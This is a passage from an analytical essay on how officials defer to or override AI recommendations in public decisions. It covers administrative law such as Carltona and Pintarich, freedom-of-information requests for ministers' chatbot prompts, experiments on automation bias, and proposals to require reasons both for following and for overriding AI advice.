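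But an official can avoid the legal consequences by considering the case properly, recording some plausible reasons and following the advice anyway. The rules against delegation and fettering therefore work better against automation bias than against defensive deference. An official who defers defensively is probably acting on an irrelevant consideration, which is a separate ground for quashing a decision. This would be hard to prove in court unless she had written her doubts down.

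The law can also conflict with advice on system design. Zerilli and colleagues recommend generally preventing people from interfering with a machine's output on any part of a task where it clearly outperforms them, because they would make the results worse. If that part includes a discretion that parliament gave to a minister, the most accurate arrangement might be unlawful without new legislation.

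### Pintarich and the letter nobody decided to send

In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. After he paid it, the office told him he still owed interest. An official had entered details into a system that produced letters from a template, and had not checked the finished letter.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive the rest of the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion and express it outwardly, and although the office had sent a letter, no one there had reached that conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

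On the majority's reasoning, a minister who reads a briefing and makes up her mind has clearly made a decision. Under the standing rule, she has reached a conclusion about the rule but perhaps not about any particular home, so an automatic closure order might not be a decision. That could help a home fighting closure, but it could hurt families who relied on an automated letter promising that their relatives' home would stay open.

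Of these cases, Pintarich comes closest to letting a government disown what its computer produced. The ruling does not bind British courts, but Sales expects them to face the same question about systems that operate without human involvement in individual cases.

### Whether the Carltona principle can cover a machine

The argument for extending the Carltona principle to machines starts from Lord Greene's own reasons. A department with millions of cases needs practical help at least as much as a wartime ministry did, and the minister still answers to parliament for the results. The principle never required the official to be separately responsible, because in law the official's decision was the minister's. A minister could answer for choosing a bad system, just as Lord Greene expected a minister to answer for choosing too junior an official.

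Opponents reply that answering to parliament worked because ministers headed a chain of officials who could explain what they had done, refuse an improper instruction and face discipline. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracies depend on staff who respond to penalties, and that AI systems do not respond to them. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) uses the Carltona principle to challenge machine-learning decisions that have no accountable and identifiable human behind them. A faulty system can also do more harm than a poor official who mishandles a hundred cases, because it repeats its error in every similar case.

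Parliament has already dealt with the problem for some benefit decisions. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make them for the secretary of state, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. Opponents of extending Carltona can argue that this provision would have been unnecessary if the principle already covered computers. Supporters can reply that parliament was only removing doubt.

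The opponents have the safer position for now. Sales said that nobody can assume the principle extends to an automated system, and if a department wrongly relied on it, thousands of its decisions could be unlawful. The 1998 Act also suggests a compromise, because it keeps a human responsible for the computer without requiring anyone to review every case.

A minister could not pass blame to the machine, whether or not the Carltona principle covers automated decisions. If it does, the decisions are the minister's own. If it doesn't, and no statute allows them, the minister has to explain to parliament why the department acted without legal power.

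### Reforms under way in late 2026

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added safeguards for some automated decisions from 5 February 2026. As Huq explains, when a significant decision relies on someone's personal data and was based solely on automated processing, that person can obtain information about it, make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. The safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. An AI system that briefs a minister therefore falls outside them. A department that wants to avoid these duties has to show that an official took a real part in the decision, which makes it harder for that official to blame the system later.

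The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing automated decisions across the public sector. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) calls a coherent legal framework for these decisions arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". It notes that it is unsettled whether a department may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. The review could lead to a general framework, separate rules for particular departments, or only a guide to good practice. The review still seems to be at an early stage. The Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists it among 20 projects in progress in April 2026, but the table of public law projects in the Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) omits it.

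Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants faster action. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, describes the law as "patchy and confused". The committee also objects that AI developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A public body could then have to answer for a fault that only the developer could have discovered.

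Australia has moved slowly since the Robodebt inquiry recommended a legal framework for automated decision-making in 2023. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it asked the attorney-general to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, but The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the government had still not committed to introducing such safeguards. OPAX's record of the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* lists no stage after its second reading, on the day Chaney introduced it.

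The New Zealand Law Commission is also reviewing the law, and has defined automated decision-making to include systems that only inform or recommend. Unlike the new British safeguards, that definition would cover an AI system that briefs a minister.

### Minab and the human who makes the final decision

Governments and AI companies often say that a human makes the final decision. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 severely tested that assurance. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

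AI's part in that strike is much less certain than its part in the wider campaign. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

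Even if Amodei's statement is correct, it may reveal little about how carefully anyone decided. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers working around the clock could have given each target up to 29 minutes of one officer's attention, while two officers could have given it less than three. Some targets may also have been approved before the war began. The pace is a reason to ask whether the reviewers were rubber-stamping targets, but it isn't enough to establish whether they were.

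The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so there was no official public account of who approved the target, what that person knew about the building, or who was responsible for the mistake. American cabinet members answer to the president and are not subject to British-style ministerial responsibility, but the difference between answering for a mistake and being culpable for it still applies. The US government has to answer for the strike whatever the software did. An individual's culpability depends partly on whether they had the time and information to reject the target.

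The reports also do not establish that the officers deferred to the system to avoid blame. They may simply have trusted it, and if someone ignored a warning, the person who approved the strike may never have seen that warning.

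## AI advice on the record: information requests and public inquiries

Anyone investigating the Minab strike would want to know what the software recommended and how the officers responded. Spoken advice from a colleague may leave no record, but many AI systems store every recommendation. An investigator who already knows the outcome can then compare the recommendation with the decision.

Merely keeping an AI system's recommendations on file can make it riskier for an official to override them. Suppose the care-home system's recommendations are not kept. An inspector who sends her team to the wrong home gets 2 units of blame whether she followed the system or overrode it, because the visible mistake is the same. If the recommendation is on file, she might get only 1 unit for wrongly following it, because she can point to it, and 3 for wrongly overriding it. To minimise her expected blame,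 she would then override the system only if she was more than 75 per cent sure it was wrong, rather than 50 per cent, even though the system is no more accurate than before.

### Judging advice after the outcome

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent on the same evidence.

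The system gave home A a 70 per cent chance of a serious failing. If the inspector visits home B instead and residents at A suffer, a reviewer may read that 70 per cent as a near-certainty. Hindsight should also count against her if she follows bad advice and visits A, because the signs of trouble at B will look obvious later. But she may never have written down her suspicions about B, whereas the system stores its prediction automatically.

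Investigations also tend to start from failures. If the inspector overrides the system 100 times and is right 65 times, any inquiry will probably concern one of the 35 wrong overrides. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the jury experiments on radiologists, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* that a radiologist may have been right to disagree with the AI a hundred times, but the one mistake "is now in the patient's file".

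### Radiologists who expected the AI's answer to be kept

In an earlier experiment, published in 2023, Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether such a record changes what radiologists do. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and said whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI the first time. In later sessions they saw results that they believed came from an AI program, but the researchers had written these and made 12 of them wrong (eight false alarms and four false all-clears).

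The researchers told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. The results on the screen were the same in both sessions. The table covers the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results and five of the six radiologists. The researchers excluded the sixth because he or she had not fully believed the cover story.

| Mistake | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
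|---|---|---|---|
| Needless follow-up after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer after a false all-clear | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Radiologists ordered more needless follow-ups when they expected the results to be kept (p = 0.03). The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

This is the most direct evidence that professionals defer more when a record of their disagreement will survive, but it is fragile. Five radiologists judging eight false alarms made 40 decisions in each session, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points amounts to about two decisions. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and could not be sued. Bernstein and colleagues think the effect would be larger in a real clinic, but they did not test this. They also did not ask what the radiologists privately believed, so some may simply have taken a program more seriously if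 its results went into the file.

Fear of the record explains at most a small part of the AI's influence. False alarms raised needless follow-ups by 34.6 percentage points when results were kept and by 29.1 points when the radiologists expected them to be deleted. Misplaced trust is a more likely cause of most of the errors. In the last session, the supposed AI also drew a box around suspicious areas, and missed cancers fell from 33.0 to 20.7 per cent even though the results were again kept. This was a bigger improvement than deletion brought, but practice may have helped because that session always came last.

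### Journalists' requests for ministers' prompts

Journalists can also seek officials' records under freedom of information laws, which let anyone request information that a public body holds. In January 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received a request for the full ChatGPT history of its secretary of state, Peter Kyle. DSIT's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) records that the department withheld the history. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that it did so because the history included personal prompts. New Scientist, which had made the request, then asked only for prompts Kyle had written in an official capacity.

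This time the department agreed to the request. DSIT's *Response* (2025) of 11 March contains seven questions Kyle asked ChatGPT, with the answers. He asked which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion means and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The answer about small businesses ended with possible remedies, including grants, but Kyle did not ask ChatGPT to recommend a decision.

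Three days later someone requested the prompts of four other ministers in the department, including Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser. DSIT refused the request in its *Response* (2025) of 10 April. The department held relevant material, but it argued that checking so much for exempt information would be a "grossly oppressive burden", which made the request legally "vexatious".

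*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes how the campaign group AlgorithmWatch requested the chatbot prompts that Germany's chancellor and two ministers had used in an "official capacity", and received none. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his function as minister. Yet Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. The ministry may regard this as private thinking. If so, the public can learn which podcasts a minister asked about but not how a chatbot helped him form his views.

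Other requests produced no records. The Scottish Government replied that its ministers had confirmed they did not use such tools for government business. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the ICO, the British regulator, accepted that the Home Office probably held no information covered by a request about its use of ChatGPT.

### Whether prompts and answers are official records

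Under the ICO's May 2026 guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, FOI law covers both the prompts and the answers when staff use AI for work. If the AI tool stores past conversations, the public body must search them when a request covers them.

American law is less settled. According to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), no court had published a decision on officials' conversations with chatbots by September. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* treats prompts and answers as public records in North Carolina. In *25-ORD-365* (2025), however, the Kentucky Attorney General's office let Louisville withhold the ChatGPT histories of its mayor's staff. The office compared prompts to preliminary notes and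 reasoned that the answers could only be drafts because city policy required a human to review every one. On this reasoning, the rule that keeps a human responsible for the decision also allows the city to withhold the AI's advice from the public.

WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records largely sided with the state government in a similar dispute. The government released only one conversation, which was about housing reform, and the governor's housing plan contained similar proposals. His administration said the chat "did not meaningfully influence" the plan, but no one could confirm or refute this from the log alone.

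Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026), an AI answer that a US federal agency saves and relies on in a decision is likely to be a federal record, while one that the agency does not act on is likely not to be. A recommendation that an official considers and rejects does not clearly fit either category. If agencies treat rejected advice as unused, they may preserve the recommendations that officials followed and lose those that officials overrode. Officials would then have less to fear from overriding the AI, but nobody could later find a warning they had ignored. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use insulate their decisions from oversight.

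Disclosure depends heavily on who receives the request. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the journalist Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 American local governments for chatbot conversations about drafting laws. Some refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent all 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions. An official elsewhere who judged by Spell's case would have overestimated the risk of journalists obtaining their chats.

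### What a public inquiry can compel

A public inquiry with legal powers is harder to refuse than an information request. In April 2023 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry ordered the Cabinet Office to hand over Boris Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages, diaries and notebooks. The Cabinet Office objected that some of the material was "unambiguously irrelevant" and challenged the order in court. In July the High Court ruled that the Inquiry's chair, Hallett, could examine the material to decide what was relevant and return the rest.

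Under the Inquiries Act 2005, failing without a reasonable excuse to comply with an inquiry's order to produce evidence is a criminal offence. The Act covers information recorded in any form, which would presumably include a minister's chatbot history. The inquiry's chair decides whether an objection to the order is reasonable, whereas DSIT could itself reject a journalist's request as too burdensome.

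Even a public inquiry cannot obtain messages that no longer exist. About 5,000 WhatsApp messages from the first half of 2020 were missing from Johnson's phone, although he said he had not removed any. Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, had deleted her messages but said that anything important was in the official record. Ken Thomson, a senior Scottish official, had reminded colleagues in a WhatsApp group that information requests could cover their messages, and joked about "plausible deniability". These messages were between people, but officials can delete chats with an AI system just as easily.

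### Following, avoiding or steering the advice

The simplest response to a stored recommendation is to follow it. Officials can also stop asking for advice, much as some Robodebt officials avoided putting problems in writing. That removes the risk of a recorded disagreement, but they lose any good advice the system would have given. Ministers also have some reason to keep quiet about using AI. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, set off a debate about AI in government when he said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT for a second opinion. No known study measures whether such reactions, or the release of Kyle's prompts, made other ministers use AI less.

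An official who wants AI advice without leaving a record of it might use a personal account or turn off the chat history. This can be illegal, but a records officer cannot search an account they don't know about. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* warns public ports in Washington State that unsaved chats could amount to unlawful destruction of public records.

An official can also word the prompt to get the answer she wants. AlgorithmWatch tested how easily this could happen by asking a chatbot to draft replies to emails about AI regulation from two German politicians' offices, both of which asked for an evidence-based view. The chatbot judged that the evidence favoured strong regulation when the email came from a centre-left office worried about market concentration, and caution when it came from a centre-right office worried about compliance costs. It expressed medium confidence both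 times. Other changes of wording had no such effect, and Marsh does not present the tests as a measure of how often answers reverse.

An official who had already made up her mind could put the same question to an AI several ways and file only the answer that agreed with her to cover herself. A reader who saw only that answer would think she had followed independent advice. The full history would show what she had done, which is an argument for keeping prompts as well as answers. Spell's history contains a cruder example. Residents were angry about a zoning decision made without the public hearing that state law required, and Wilkins (2026) reports in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* that Spell asked ChatGPT to reword a reply "without sound like we broke the law". Spell wanted help with an email rather than a decision, but the prompt revealed more than the finished email would have.

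Most of these options are more useful to ministers than to caseworkers. The care-home inspector receives a recommendation automatically, in a system her employer controls, and her supervisor can read it without making an information request. She can only follow the recommendation or override it and leave a record of doing so.

### Whether disclosure makes officials less candid

Governments often defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure has a chilling effect, meaning that officials give blander advice or stop writing it down. Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) looked for this effect in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK*, partly by interviewing officials. They found only isolated evidence, and the law's effect was hard to separate from other influences, such as fear of leaks. Interviews may miss some cases, because officials who avoid writing things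 down have little reason to admit it. But ministers who complain about chilling effects also have an interest in secrecy.

The US Federal Reserve provides a better comparison. Until 1993, most members of the committee that sets interest rates did not know that the Fed was keeping transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, so researchers could compare what members said before and after they knew that outsiders would read the transcripts. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat found that less experienced members conformed more but also prepared more thoroughly. Their measure of members' influence on the debate suggested that the gain from better preparation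 was larger than the loss from conformity.

People therefore changed what they said even with a five-year delay. The Fed's members were talking to one another, so the result does not establish how officials would treat a machine's advice. It does suggest that a record could make officials check a recommendation more carefully and be more reluctant to reject it.

### Deleting the advice or delaying its release

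Deleting recommendations after each decision would remove the evidence that makes a wrong override look worse. The radiology experiment suggests that this could reduce deference slightly. Officials who had followed the advice would also be less able to cite it in their defence, so they would have less to gain from following it.

Deleting AI recommendations would prevent anyone from investigating the system properly. Missing files already kept the second Dutch inquiry from reconstructing the benefits division's risk model, and deletion would create the same problem on purpose. It would hide wrong recommendations that officials followed and correct warnings they ignored. An office would also lose the data it needs to find out whether overriding the AI improves decisions.

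Delayed publication is a better compromise for ministers' conversations with AI. A minister could explore an unpopular option without the press reporting it the next day, and an inquiry could still obtain the log. But the delay would do little to protect a caseworker whose supervisor can see immediately when she overrides the AI.

A more complete record might better protect an official who overrides AI advice. If her office also kept the results of her successful overrides, an inquiry could weigh one failure against all the times she had been right.

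## Duties to give reasons for following and for overriding AI

The Home Office asks officials for reasons only when they reject its immigration tool's advice. An office that does this treats accepting and rejecting advice unequally, even if it keeps a full record. One proposal would have officials give reasons for following a recommendation as well as for departing from it, and "the system advised it" would not count as a reason.

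Officials would not have to make an independent case for every recommendation they accept. If tests show that the system is right about 90 per cent of homes like this one, the care-home inspector could cite that figure, as long as she also said what she had checked to see whether this home was an exception.

### How the duty changes the threshold

The inspector overrides the recommendation when p, the probability that it is wrong, exceeds O / (O + F), where O is the blame she would bear for a wrong override and F is the blame for wrongly following. If O is 3 units and F is 1, the threshold is 75 per cent. If she has to defend each acceptance in her own words, a reviewer can criticise her reasoning when she follows bad advice, so F might rise to 2. The threshold then drops to 3/5, or 60 per cent, and an inspector who puts p at 65 per cent sends the team where she thinks the trouble is. If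 F also reaches 3, the threshold is 50 per cent.

A duty to explain both choices also removes a difference in effort. If only overrides need an explanation, and writing one bothers an official as much as w units of blame, her threshold is (O + w) / (O + F). With w at 0.4 and the original levels of blame, that is 85 per cent. When both choices need an explanation, w cancels out and the threshold returns to 75 per cent, even if attitudes to blame haven't changed.

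Equal blame can be harsh or mild. With O and F both at 3, the inspector who puts p at 65 per cent expects 1.05 units of blame from her better option, up from 0.65 under the old rule. If the office instead lowers O to 1 and leaves F at 1, the threshold is still 50 per cent, but she expects only 0.35 units. An office that wants honest overrides would therefore do better to forgive reasonable ones than to punish more acceptances.

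Giving reasons also might not raise F, because a careful explanation might excuse a mistake in either following or overriding the AI. If it halved both O and F, the threshold would stay at 75 per cent.

### Who has to explain what under existing rules

English common law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons, but courts have required them in particular cases, several of which involved a decision-maker departing from advice. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that a home secretary who set a life prisoner's minimum term had to explain any departure from the term the judges had recommended. In *Oakley* (2017), the Court of Appeal required reasons from councillors who had approved a football stadium in the green belt against their planning officers' advice. When councillors follow their officers' advice, courts can usually treat the officers' report as the councillors'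 reasons.

A court can reasonably let a decision-maker adopt an adviser's argument if the adviser has written a report. A risk score may come with no argument to adopt, so a court that treated it the same way would be accepting "the system advised it" as a reason.

In Canada, the duty to explain a decision depends on its outcome. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to explain how and why they made a decision. A general explanation on a website is enough for the least consequential systems. For more consequential ones, anyone refused a benefit or service, or facing regulatory action, must get an individual explanation. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also apply when the system only assists an officer who makes the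 final decision. An official who refuses a claim must therefore explain the refusal whether she followed the system or overrode it. If she approves the claim, she does not owe the claimant an individual explanation, even if the system advised against approval.

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight and explanation separately. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. It doesn't require them to give reasons for following or overriding that output. It also does little about defensive deference, since an official who is aware of automation bias can still follow bad advice to protect herself.

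The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk AI system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right clearly covers decisions that follow the system, but it is less clear that an override is based on the system's output. Officials who follow the system could therefore have to explain more than those who override it, which is the reverse of the Home Office's rule.

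These provisions have different timetables. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that the main high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Certain systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Cuatrecasas says the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14 but not Article 86. The right to an explanation therefore seems to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have also been postponed, so people may not be able to use it before December 2027.

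Some American states have also passed laws on their own use of AI. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building frameworks from inventories, impact assessments, central oversight and human review. A duty to review a recommendation does not necessarily require the official to give reasons for either following or overriding it.

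British guidance comes closest to the proposal. The ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to log what human reviewers decide, including any override, and what they considered in reaching the final decision. This requirement appears to apply also when reviewers accept the AI's recommendation. However, the log is internal, and the guidance does not rule out recording "the system advised it" as the reason.

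### Whether having to justify a decision improves it

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments. Accountability made people think more carefully only if they knew about it before forming an opinion and had to answer to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience cared more about how they reached the decision (process accountability) than about whether it turned out well (outcome accountability). People who knew what the audience wanted tended to agree with it, and people who had already committed themselves tended to look for arguments to defend themselves.

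An inspector who explains her decisions to the manager who bought the AI system knows what that manager wants to hear. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, requiring her to give reasons both for following and for overriding the system might then produce more fluent agreement with it. Her reasons would be more useful if she gave them to an auditor outside her chain of command, who judged them before learning what happened at the two homes.

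*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested how accountability affects people's use of automated advice. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely to miss a problem because the computer had not flagged it. They were also less likely to follow the computer's advice when more reliable information contradicted it.

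*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a related experiment that shows how common these errors can be. Eighty students carried out simulated flight tasks, half of them with a computer aid that was right 94 per cent of the time. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On average, they still obeyed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.2 of the same events. Overall, though, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

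Later results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

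These experiments concern trust and attention. They show that accountability can reduce automation bias, at least in students. But none made a wrong override riskier for the participant than a wrong acceptance, so they don't establish that requiring reasons both for following and for overriding AI would reduce deference meant to avoid blame.

### Measures that would support the duty

An official could record her own view before seeing the recommendation. Jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who had read the scan first, so recording a view might lower O. It might also raise F, because the file would show that she had thought home B was the one with the trouble and then followed the system to home A without new evidence. Such a file is probably the closest an office will get to a written record of defensive deference. An official who fears blame could defeat the measure by recording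 a vague first view.

Audits matter as much as reasons. In May 2026 the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) published a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It recommends recording and analysing every override, and auditing a sample of decision logs, with 10 per cent as an example. Suppose an office handles 1,000 recommendations and overrides 50. If auditors check all 50 overrides and a tenth of the 950 acceptances, they are ten times as likely to see a wrong override as a wrong acceptance. If only the auditors would notice these mistakes, and they blame both kinds equally, O is 1 and F is 0.1, so the threshold is 91 per cent. Checking 14.5 per cent of each kind of decision would take the same number of audits and lower the threshold to 50 per cent, but the auditors would see only about seven overrides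 and learn less from them.

The checklist also includes better ideas, such as testing staff periodically without the system, letting them halt it without fear of reprisal, and responding to failures by looking for their causes, "not scapegoating".

Publishing error rates would give officials evidence to cite whether they follow or override an AI recommendation. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations can disclose error rates, and how errors differ between groups, without exposing trade secrets or helping people game the system. If the errors showed a suspicious pattern, the organisation would have to explain itself and disclose more. This would put some of the duty to give reasons on the people who chose the system.

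### Empty reasons and extra work

Officials can evade the duty to give reasons by writing "I have reviewed the file and agree" every time, or by having an AI system write a persuasive paragraph for whichever choice they have made. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for assessing such systems, lists reasons produced by the system among the measures that can reduce risk. Those reasons may help the claimant, but they are not evidence that the official thought about the case.

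The public seems to notice empty reasons. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, presented 4,250 people in Germany with decisions about refugees, daycare places and university admissions. Some decisions came with no reasons, some cited only "applicable regulations" or general criteria, and some applied the criteria to the person's case. Participants thought the decisions with individual reasons were fairer, whether a human or a machine had made them. But they could not check whether the reasons were the real ones, so a specific reason invented afterwards might have seemed just as fair.

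The EDPS suggests occasionally planting a wrong recommendation to keep operators alert. This could also make it riskier for officials to give empty reasons, because an inspector who explains in detail why she agrees with a planted error has probably not looked at the file. The office would have to stop any decision based on the planted error before it affected anyone.

Workload is a more serious problem. If an explanation takes five minutes, explaining 50 overrides takes about four hours, but explaining all 1,000 decisions takes 83 hours, which is more than two weeks of one person's time. Officials under that pressure would write and think less. Spatola argues that productivity targets and a shortage of time already make it rational to rely on the machine.

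The office could instead ask for full reasons in every serious case and in a random tenth of the rest. Officials would know in advance that the office might ask, but they would find out whether they had to give reasons only after deciding. Giving reasons would take about eight hours per 1,000 routine decisions, and the requirement would apply equally to acceptances and overrides.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

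Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policies, of which 20 restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Most research suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect. The policies still make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because it can promise that someone will catch the system's mistakes.

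Green criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court for allowing a judge to use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing partly on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, using it is pointless, and if it is, the judge's discretion does not make a bad score safe. A duty to give reasons for both following and overriding the score would at least force a judge to say whether it was allowed to change the sentence.

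But that does not answer Green's objection, because raising F puts more blame on a caseworker for following a system that somebody else bought, and her written reasons would make it easier to scapegoat her. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability.

Green would require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval. This is compatible with requiring officials to give reasons for both following and overriding AI, and that requirement would be hard to defend without it. A minister who approves a system would then have to explain why it was good enough to follow, which a caseworker usually cannot do. Where an algorithm is unjust even when accurate, as critics say of police facial recognition, Green would ban it,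 and better reasons from officials would only make it look more respectable.

### When the adviser is better than the official

Lowering the threshold helps only if officials' doubts are sound. Suppose recommendations are wrong in just 40 of every 100 cases where the inspector thinks they have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. With a threshold of 75 per cent, she follows the advice and makes 40 mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 60 per cent leads her to override it and make 60 mistakes. Most bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues were in roughly this position.

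People can also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so doctors may lose more by ignoring current ones.

Supporters of the duty can reply that it rewards good reasons rather than overrides, and that officials would still have to defend a bad override. This only partly answers the objection, because equal blame can itself increase mistakes, as the calculation above shows. If tests show that officials' doubts are usually wrong, an office has a good case for making overrides harder.

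### A trial of symmetric reasons

Green recommends testing people and algorithms together in stages, first with members of the public, then with practitioners in a laboratory, and only then in real offices. For inspectors, the laboratory stage could use old cases in which investigators had visited both homes, so researchers would know the right answer to each.

Every inspector would record a confidential first view and the probability that it was right. Researchers would then randomly assign inspectors to explain only their decisions to override the system, to explain decisions both to follow and to override it, or to explain neither. Within each of the first two groups, half would send their reasons to a manager known to favour the system and half to an independent auditor. Comparing these halves would test Lerner and Tetlock's point about the audience.

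The main measure should be how often inspectors choose the wrong home when they disagree with the system. Counting overrides would make the duty look successful even if it encouraged bad ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 50 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 390 disagreements under each rule. If inspectors disagreed with the system in 5 per cent of cases, researchers would need some 7,800 cases per rule, so they would do better to select cases where disagreement was likely.

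Researchers should also ask inspectors how much blame they expect for each kind of mistake. If requiring reasons for both following and overriding the AI changed decisions without changing those expectations, the effect would probably come from closer attention or from equal paperwork for both choices, rather than from less fear of overriding. A later trial in a working office should last well over a year, because the effect of Kentucky's release recommendations faded over time and officials may need time to learn which stock phrases their auditors accept.
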